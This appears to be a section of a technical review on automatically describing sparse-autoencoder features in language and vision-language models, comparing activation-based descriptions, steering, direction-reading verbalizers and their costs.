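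The inputs that activate a feature can differ considerably from its effects on the model's output. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that seems to anticipate a next word related to applications. The experts' description, which said this, scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input patterns scored 85.5%. Detection tests only how well a description identifies the inputs that activate the feature. The agent had a steering tool for such features but rarely used it, because the results didn't improve its score.

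He and colleagues separately measured how well descriptions identified the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. In the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, their descriptions remained good at identifying activating inputs but became worse at identifying the text the model produced when the researchers amplified the feature. A good description of what activates a feature may therefore reveal little about its effect.

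The effect of steering also depends on its strength. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a strength of about 2 to 3 worked best in their setup and higher values produced gibberish. A weak effect may mean that the feature has little influence, or that the researcher chose the wrong strength.

### Steering with a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used steering to describe image features. They gave a vision-language model a plain white image, added a feature's direction to the part of the network that processes images, asked the model what it saw, and took its answer as the feature's description.

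The table compares this method with descriptions based on the five most strongly activating images, and with a combination of the two that steers the model while it processes those images. The scores are for Gemma 3, with the active regions highlighted in the example images. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the CSP tests.

| Method | AUROC | Average activation on generated images |
|---|---|---|
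| Steering with a blank image | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| Top five images | 0.791 | 0.364 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.505 |

Steering alone produced worse descriptions than example images did, but it provided information that the images didn't. For one feature, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of intertwining branches with small berries. The bird seems to have been present in the top images without being what the feature detects. Steering used a blank image, which contained no bird for the model to describe.

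Ferrando and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 300 features where the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active regions. The top-image method described an animal instead of the background for 125 of them. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced this number to 23, so much of the improvement is possible without steering. The error is probably less common overall, because these features were selected for their large differences.

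Descriptions from the top images were generally better when steering produced a similar description. The two methods are likely to make different mistakes, so agreement between them could help researchers decide which descriptions to trust.

### Reading a feature's direction

Meng and colleagues' SAEVerbalizer adds a feature's direction to a language model's internal state while the model reads a fixed request for a description. The model then writes a description instead of continuing ordinary text.

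In the best setup, a judge found that 52% of SAEVerbalizer's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for a broad sample of features, and 81% for a group that the SAE's training had prioritised. Before training, both figures were below 3%. But agreeing with descriptions based on top-activating text doesn't make a description correct. For one feature, Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's was "forever". The strongest token was always "forever", so SAEVerbalizer's description may be better even if a judge counts it as a disagreement.

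A feature's direction shows what the feature adds to the network's internal state when it is active, but not which inputs activate it. The feature for words starting with S has the same direction whether or not it activates on "short", so a researcher has to run the network on that word to find out whether it is an exception.

### Cost

The cost of these methods varies widely. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini makes 13 calls to the language model per feature, at a total cost of $0.0061, compared with one call and $0.0002 for a one-step description. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. For an SAE with 16,384 features, one-step descriptions would cost about $3, InterpAgent about $100, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent between about $6,400 and $28,000.

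SAEExplainer does most of its computation during training. For the smaller models, each training stage took about an hour on one graphics processor, and preparing the data for each round of feedback took three or four hours. The trained model then needs to generate only one short text per description. A researcher could use such a model to describe every feature, and use the agent only for the few whose exact boundaries matter.
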